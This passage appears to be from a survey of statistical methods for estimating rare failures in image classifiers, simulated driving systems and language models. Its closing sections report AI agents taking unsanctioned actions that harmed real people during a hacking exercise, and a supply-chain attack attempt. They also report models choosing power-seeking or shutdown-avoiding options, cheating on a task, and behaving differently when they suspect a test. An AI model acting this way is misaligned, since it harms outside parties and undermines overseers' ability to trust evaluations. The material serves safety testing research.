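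With ensembles as surrogates, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the easier image datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. These savings are based on the median squared error over many repetitions. The median hardly reflects the few repetitions in which a confident error that the surrogate missed is sampled and given a large weight, so it is a poor measure of how the method handles rare failures. Kossen and colleagues do limit the weights by setting a minimum selection probability.

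In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the method's compute enough to make it practical for language models. Their surrogate is a language model that sees a few labelled examples in its prompt and needs no further training. It can be much smaller than the model under test. On four text classification tasks, the error of the estimated loss was a median of 32% lower than with random sampling.

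The method failed on film reviews when a 70-billion-parameter model served as its own surrogate. The researchers traced this to wrong labels. They examined 45 reviews for which the model gave the recorded label a probability below 0.7%, and found that 75% of those labels were wrong. The estimator cannot distinguish a wrong label on an easy review from a confident error, so real confident errors should also make the method fail.

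Berrada and colleagues also estimate the uncertainty from a single test run by resampling the labels it collected. With at least 100 labels, their 95% intervals for the squared error contained the true value about 94% of the time in most settings. But resampling can only reuse outcomes already in the sample. If the 500 draws from the low group in the worked example contain no failures, every resample will contain none, and the estimated uncertainty in that group's failure rate will be zero.

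*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends active testing to models that write text. The method groups inputs by the semantic entropy of surrogate models' answers, then divides the labels between the groups by an approximate Neyman allocation. This reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling and saved 22.9% of the labelling budget on average. Savings of this size help with routine evaluation but make little difference to a team that would need millions of labels to confirm a very low failure rate.

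### Simulating rare crashes

Much larger savings are possible when a tester can create inputs instead of drawing them from a pool. Importance sampling deliberately produces dangerous situations more often than they occur in use, then weights the results to correct for this. If $P(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ in use and $Q(x)$ its probability in the tests, the failure rate is

$$p = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,z(x)$$

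where $z(x)$ is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. The two $Q(x)$ terms cancel, so the tests give the right rate on average for any $Q$ that covers every situation in which the system can fail.

Suppose a car ahead brakes suddenly in thick fog on one drive in 100,000, and the system under test crashes on 20% of those drives, or one drive in 500,000 overall. A tester who uses this situation in half of 1,000 simulations will see about 100 crashes. Each crash gets a weight equal to the situation's real frequency divided by its frequency in the simulations, which is 0.00001/0.5, or 1/50,000. The weights of 100 crashes add up to 1/500, and dividing that by the 1,000 simulations gives an estimated rate of one crash in 500,000 drives.

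The tester rarely knows beforehand which situations are dangerous. Rare-event simulation searches for them step by step. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied it to a complete driving system, including its vision network, in simulated highway traffic. They modelled the other drivers on recordings of real traffic and measured danger by how close in time the car came to a collision. Their search used the cross-entropy method:

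1. Simulate drives from the current distribution of traffic conditions, starting with the realistic one.
2. Pick out the most dangerous drives.
3. Shift the distribution towards the conditions in those drives, and repeat.
4. Estimate the rate of dangerous events from the weighted results.

This was 2 to 20 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic at random. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, later reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves at critical moments, and left uneventful moments out of the training. Uesato and colleagues also used importance sampling when estimating failure rates with their learned predictor.

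### What the estimates assume about the inputs

Each of these estimates applies to a particular distribution of inputs, which for a fixed pool is the pool itself. If high-scored inputs made up 30% of the inputs in use, rather than the 10% in the worked pool, the failure rate would be 3.07% instead of 1.09%, even if the rate within each group stayed the same. A tester who knows the new shares can change the weights to match. But a failure that occurs once in a million inputs has a 99% chance of being absent from a pool of 10,000, and if it is absent, changing the weights can't reveal it.

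Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, build the distribution into their measure of robustness. They divide the possible inputs into small regions, measure how well the network resists small changes within each one, and weight the result by how likely an input is to fall there:

$$R = \sum_{\text{regions}} P(\text{region}) \times \text{robustness in the region}$$

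Huang and colleagues argue that tests which ignore how likely users are to send each input waste effort on inputs that users will hardly ever send. This is a good argument for a team that wants fewer failures overall, but it is weaker for dangerous failures, since rare inputs can still account for most of the harm. They also estimate the probabilities from the training data, which may contain almost no information about conditions missing from it.

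Simulations depend on a model of the world in the same way. If the traffic model makes sudden braking in fog ten times too rare, the estimated rate of the resulting crashes will be ten times too low, however many drives the tester simulates.

Even with the right distribution, the ranking signal can miss the dangerous region. In the runway example, one image of a wet seam ranked last among 10,000. Labeling the top 1,000 images would miss it, while labeling 1,000 at random would have a 10% chance of finding it. With DeepEST's mix, only about 200 of 1,000 draws would be random, so the chance would be about 2% if the score gave the seam almost no weight. If DeepEST found the image, it would estimate the rate of this failure at about 0.5%, which is about fifty times the true rate.

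A tester can use the random draws to put an upper limit on the rate of failures that the signal misses. If 200 random draws turn up no dangerous failures, the rule of three gives a limit of 1.5%. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 random draws with no dangerous failures, no matter how well the ranking finds other kinds of failure.

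## Language model failures that appear only occasionally

The estimates so far assume that each input either always causes a failure or never does. That suits an image classifier, which normally gives the same output every time it receives the same image. A language model usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so it can refuse a harmful request 99 times and comply on the hundredth. Some ranking signals, such as neuron coverage at the end of the prompt, are computed before the model picks any token of its response, so they are the same whether it then refuses or complies.

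### The chance of seeing a failure

If a model fails on a prompt with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $N$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

For a failure that happens once in a thousand tries, this is 0.5% after five tries and 13.9% after 150. The table gives the chance for other rates:

| Failure rate per try | 5 tries | 150 tries | 10,000 tries |
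|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 41% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 78% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 13.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 1.5% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0005% | 0.015% | 1% |

A tester needs to run the same prompt about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand failure, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. A service that received that prompt a million times a day would produce about 1,000 such failures in that day.

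### Repeating the same prompts under stress

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrows a method from electronics, where engineers use heat, vibration or high voltage to make weak parts fail sooner. For a language model, the main stress is a higher temperature. The raw token scores are divided by the temperature, as in temperature scaling, so raising it makes unusual answers more common. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, and repeated answers are nearly identical.

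Broadwater tested several models in two rounds on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. The first round imitated an ordinary benchmark, running each prompt three times at a temperature of zero. The second ran the same prompts many more times at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Models with similar scores in the first round sometimes had substantially different failure rates in the second.

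The second round changed both the number of tries and the temperature, so some of the difference may come from the temperature. The study also counted as a failure every response that its automatic judge did not label safe and coherent. This included gibberish, which makes a model unreliable but is rarely dangerous. Broadwater acknowledges that repeated answers from a commercial service may not be fully independent, which would make the estimates less certain than they look.

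### Choosing which prompts to try again

Trying each of 5,694 prompts 150 times means generating and judging about 854,000 responses. Broadwater and Broadwater therefore asked whether a few tries per prompt could show which prompts should get the remaining tries. They used two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B.

The extra tries roughly doubled the number of prompts known to produce an unsafe response from Qwen and raised it from 84 to 290 for Gemma. Gemma's overall rate of unsafe responses was 0.63% both times. The researchers define a hidden failure as a prompt that produced no unsafe response in five tries but at least one in a separate run of 150. Qwen had 790 hidden failures among 4,923 prompts, and Gemma had 214 among 5,610.

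Their ranking method is a learned ranker like those in the earlier sections:

1. Try every prompt five times and have a judge model label each response.
2. Describe each prompt by an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and by 35 simple features such as its length and readability.
3. Train a model made of many small decision trees to predict failures from these descriptions.
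4. Set aside the prompts that have already failed, and rank the others by their predicted chance of failure.
5. Spend the remaining tries on the prompts at the top.

The researchers grouped prompts by the type of request and never trained the ranker on prompts from the group it was scoring. They then used the 150 tries to check the whole ranking. The top 10% of prompts contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with about 10% expected in a random tenth.

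Simpler rankings came close. The next table shows how many times more hidden failures each method found in its top 10% than random choice would:

| Ranking | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had failed | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of the 20 most similar prompts that had failed | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Logistic regression on the same descriptions | 1.63 | 1.54 |
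| Decision trees | 2.54 | 1.87 |

For Qwen, the decision trees' 95% interval is 2.30 to 2.81, which includes both similarity scores, so a tester could do about as well by looking for prompts that resemble known failures. The smaller gain for Gemma fits the earlier argument that learned rankers need examples, since the trees had only 84 failing prompts to learn from for Gemma, compared with 771 for Qwen.

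The top tenth of Qwen's ranking had room for 493 prompts, but there were 790 hidden failures, so even a perfect ranking could have put only 62% of them there. The actual ranking put about two-fifths of that maximum in the top tenth. For Gemma, a perfect ranking would have put all the hidden failures in the top tenth.

Random choice is also a weak baseline. Giving 15 more tries to every prompt takes the same total number of tries as giving 150 to a tenth of them. If every hidden failure had a rate of 1 in 50, the 15 tries would find 26% of them, about the same as the ranking found for Qwen. If the rate were 1 in 200, they would find only 7%. The ranking is therefore more useful for rarer failures, as long as they resemble the more common ones.

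Even 150 tries miss most very rare failures. A prompt that fails once in 10,000 tries has a 98.5% chance of passing all 150, and the study would count it as safe. The study's hidden failures are mostly prompts that fail between once in ten tries and once in a few hundred. The researchers also used a low temperature of 0.2, so the same prompts might fail more often in a product that uses a higher temperature. A second test, with 313 prompts and 25 tries, produced too few hidden failures to show much. One version had only two, and the ranking found one of them.

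### When the judge is wrong

People cannot read 854,000 responses, so these studies use a language model as the judge. Broadwater and Broadwater checked their judge by having one of them score 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels. The researcher and the judge agreed on 80% of the responses. The judge flagged 90 as failures, and the researcher scored 73 of those as failures, along with 23 that the judge had not flagged.

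Sampling a prompt repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm as well as the chance of catching a real failure. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 4,000, with the errors spread evenly over the prompts, about 3.7% of completely safe prompts would have at least one false alarm after 150 tries. Gemma's hidden failures made up 3.8% of its prompts (214 prompts), so false alarms at that rate could account for nearly all of them. An error rate that low is far too small to measure with 200 responses, but reading the flagged responses for the 214 prompts would show how many of the failures are real.

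In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (October 2026), Moshood, Bolante and colleagues tested the safety claims that developers publish about their own models. They found 56 such claims in the documents for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A tester could check 29 of these by sending prompts, but the benchmark used in the study had suitable prompts for only 17.

The researchers took 97 harmful requests from the benchmark, rewrote them in seven ways to make 1,836 variants, and gave each variant to both models. Automatic judges flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original request but apparently complied with a variant. People then checked whether each variant still asked for the same harmful thing and whether the model had complied. They confirmed 19 of the 312 cases (6.1%).

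This is much worse than the 81% of flags that were correct in the Gemma and Qwen check, but about half of the responses in that check were failures. Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 8% of safe responses. If half the responses are failures, 91% of its flags are right. If one in 200 is a failure, about 5% are right. The share of false alarms rises as the model gets safer, as with the crash alarms for simulated cars. Some of the 312 cases also failed the check because the rewriting had changed the request.

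The 19 confirmed cases contradicted six of the nine claims that a failure to refuse could disprove. There could be more such cases, because people checked only those that the judges had flagged. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 refused a request for racial slurs but listed some when the wording and the target group changed. It listed slurs again in all four repeat runs. Repeating the original prompt might never have revealed that failure.

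### Estimating very small probabilities

A tester who wants the failure rate of a single prompt can use importance sampling, as with the simulated crashes. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed why one answer is not enough. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models and compared each model's single likeliest answer with 10,000 random ones. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer:

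| Model | Likeliest answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's false alarms could matter here too, since one per 10,000 safe answers would make 63% of requests seem to fail. But if these errors were evenly spread, Olmo's result implies a false alarm rate of at most about two per 100,000 for its answers. So most of the increase for the other models is probably real, unless the judge raises more false alarms on their answers.

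To avoid needing 10,000 answers per request, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model:

1. Record the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, and subtract one average from the other.
2. Add a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model writes, which makes harmful answers more likely. This is called activation steering.
3. Keep the copy close to the original by mixing in the original's token probabilities, or by letting the original finish the answer.
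4. Multiply each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy, add up the results, and divide by the number of answers sampled.

Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe copy are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated failure rate is then $100/(2{,}000 \times 500)$, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling to produce matching estimates.

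That comparison left out requests for which direct sampling had found no failure in 10,000 answers, so it does not test the method on the rarest failures. Some of the published estimates are far below one in 10,000, down to five in a trillion. If the copy rarely produces the kinds of harmful answer that the original would, an estimate from a small sample can be far too low. The method also requires the model's weights, so outside testers cannot use it on most commercial models.

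Small changes in wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. For Phi-4, the estimated chance was about one in a million for "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" and 19% for "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" A precise failure rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when the next user words the same request differently. Testing several wordings a few times each may be more useful than testing one wording thousands of times.

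Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a method from statistical physics that needs only the model's answers. It starts with one answer, cuts it at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and decides whether to keep the change. A rule makes it more likely to keep answers with extreme values of some score $\phi$, so that over many steps the method samples from

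$$p_\lambda(x) \propto e^{-\lambda \phi(x)}\, p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's ordinary probability of answer $x$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours extreme scores. The researchers run the search at several values of $\lambda$ and reweight the combined results to recover the original probabilities.

The method was demonstrated on an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, in a search for stories that were unusually hard to read. With about the same number of tokens, it estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. It also found that the model unexpectedly writes some stories that repeat one syllable dozens of times.

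Readability suits this search because each edit can make a story slightly harder to read. A safety judge that outputs only yes or no can't guide the search in this way. Dorman and colleagues say testers would need a smoother score that tracks the behaviour. Their experiment also used about 400 million tokens for a single prompt and score.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also use only the original model. Their method pauses the model partway through writing several answers, then devotes more of its sampling to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the rare failure. They report more efficient and reliable estimates on safety tasks, including with large modern models. But the method still has to recognise which unfinished answers are likely to become harmful, which is difficult if a harmful answer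 starts like a harmless one.

### Forecasting failures after release

A developer also wants to know what will happen on prompts that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Their method works as follows:

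1. Estimate the failure probability $p$ of each prompt in a small test set.
2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to find the score $\psi_n$ that only one prompt in $n$ would exceed.

The line has the form

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

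where the data determine $a$ and $b$. This means that $-\ln p$ for the riskiest prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose it is 16 for the riskiest of 100 prompts and 12 for the riskiest of 1,000, so the factor is 0.75:

| Number of prompts | $-\ln p$ | Failure probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 160,000 |
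| 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 100,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |

A tester with the first 1,000 prompts could thus forecast the last two rows without ever having seen a failure.

Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 generated requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, including some with only 100 test requests, the forecasts were that accurate 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of the riskiest ten.

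Most of these forecasts concern the probability that the model writes one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. A smaller test used answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would cause a failure more than half the time.

The method assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt and users find new applications, and either would break this assumption. The forecasts also depend on ten prompts, so a test set that misses a risky topic can make them understate the risk.

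Angell and colleagues used their estimates for a similar forecast and found it reliable, but their test was easy. They made 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, then randomly chose 30% of the rewordings to make the forecast and used the other 70% to check it, so almost every request had rewordings in both parts. Keeping all rewordings of a request in the same part would have shown whether the forecast works for new requests.

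### Dangerous conduct by agents

None of the experiments above tested an agent on a long task. The closest was another part of the Jones study, which forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose an option that gave it more power, kept it from being switched off, or copied its weights elsewhere. The forecasts were off by an average of five percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But the model chose between two written options, and Jones and colleagues warn that its answers might not match its behaviour on more open-ended prompts.

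Real incidents show that agents fail intermittently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the agent also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the agent took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. If that was the true rate, a team that ran the exercise five times would have had a 31% chance of seeing none of these actions.

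A failure that occurs in one run out of five is common enough for repeated sampling to find quickly. The 3,000 runs needed for a one-in-a-thousand failure are much harder to carry out when each run is a long task, and each failure could harm someone unless the environment is sealed. Angell and colleagues give formulas for extending their method to conversations with several turns but do not test them. The extension needs a model of how the user replies, and it multiplies the weights from every turn, which would tend to make the estimate noisier as the task gets longer.

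Developers can also search records of past runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. Anthropic later found a fourth in transcripts with internet access that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

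The scan is a form of test prioritization. It runs a filter that needs little compute before a judge that needs much more, which cut the number of transcripts to review by 98%. The scan found all four known cases again and no others of similar or worse severity, which is good evidence that it works for this type of incident. But Anthropic designed it after learning what to look for. A dangerous action inside a company's own network might leave no public address in the transcript, and the filter would then discard that transcript.

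### When a model suspects a test

Repeated sampling estimates how a model behaves under test conditions, so it gives the wrong failure rate if the model behaves differently in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that properties that make AI systems easier to monitor are declining. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is watching. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs.

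A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on the effect of telling a model that its task is part of a benchmark. The task offered an obvious way to cheat, and Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task.

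With a failure rate of 34%, five tries have an 87% chance of revealing the cheating. At 7%, the chance is 30%. More tries would help a tester who only wanted to know whether the model ever cheats, but they would not correct the estimated rate, because even a million runs with the extra line would give 7%.

Models can also behave worse when they suspect that a situation is simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI hacking exercise, in which the agent had attempted a supply-chain attack, an attack on people through software they rely on. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence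 of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

A tester therefore cannot assume either that test results are too optimistic or that they are too pessimistic. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 does not show which is the case. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. It criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse as a result.

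The worst case for ranking is a model that behaves well on anything resembling a test and fails on tasks that look real. Its test record would contain few failures, and a ranker trained on that record would not learn to put realistic tasks near the top. Developers could check for this by running the same tasks in sealed environments with and without signs of a test, then comparing the failure rates and the task rankings.
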